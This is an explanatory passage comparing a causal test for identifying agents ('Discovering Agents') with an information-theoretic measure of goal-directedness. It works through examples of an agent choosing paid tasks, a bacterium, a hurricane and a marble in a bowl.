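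*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) replaces this with a causal test, under which an agent is roughly a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for AI systems and notes that researchers usually set looser conditions for agency in AI than in humans.

Suppose the kind of task that paid the agent's rent stops paying, and the other kind starts. If the agent learns of this and switches, it passes the test, even if its rent is prepaid. A hurricane fails because it would not steer away from warm water if warm water somehow began to weaken it.

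A bacterium is a harder case. If sugar became poisonous, it might keep swimming toward sugar and die, but over many generations, bacteria that avoided sugar could replace the rest. Similarly, an AI system with fixed weights might fail until someone retrained it. The test's result depends on whether the investigator counts evolution or training as part of the system.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises other assumptions behind the test. The test requires a causal model with extra variables, called mechanisms, that determine how the ordinary variables behave, but Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes something a mechanism. One can describe the same situation with or without these variables, and their algorithm finds an agent only in the description that includes them. The algorithm also assumes that the investigator knows which variables represent what an agent values,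 and it is theoretical and hard to apply.

The alternative in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses ordinary causal models to measure how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For the agent that pays its own rent, the goal "choose the paying task" improves the prediction of each choice by 0.71 bits compared with a coin toss. This figure depends on what the agent does, not on what it needs to survive. Prepaying the rent does not change it, but it would be zero if the agent ignored its messages and chose at random.

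An investigator still has to specify the possible decisions and the goals to consider. Suppose a bowl has four marked regions, and a marble always comes to rest in the lowest one. If the investigator treats the marble's final position as a decision, the goal "reach the lowest region" improves the prediction by two bits. The causal test can correct this mistake, because the marble would still roll into the lowest region if that region contained acid that would dissolve it.
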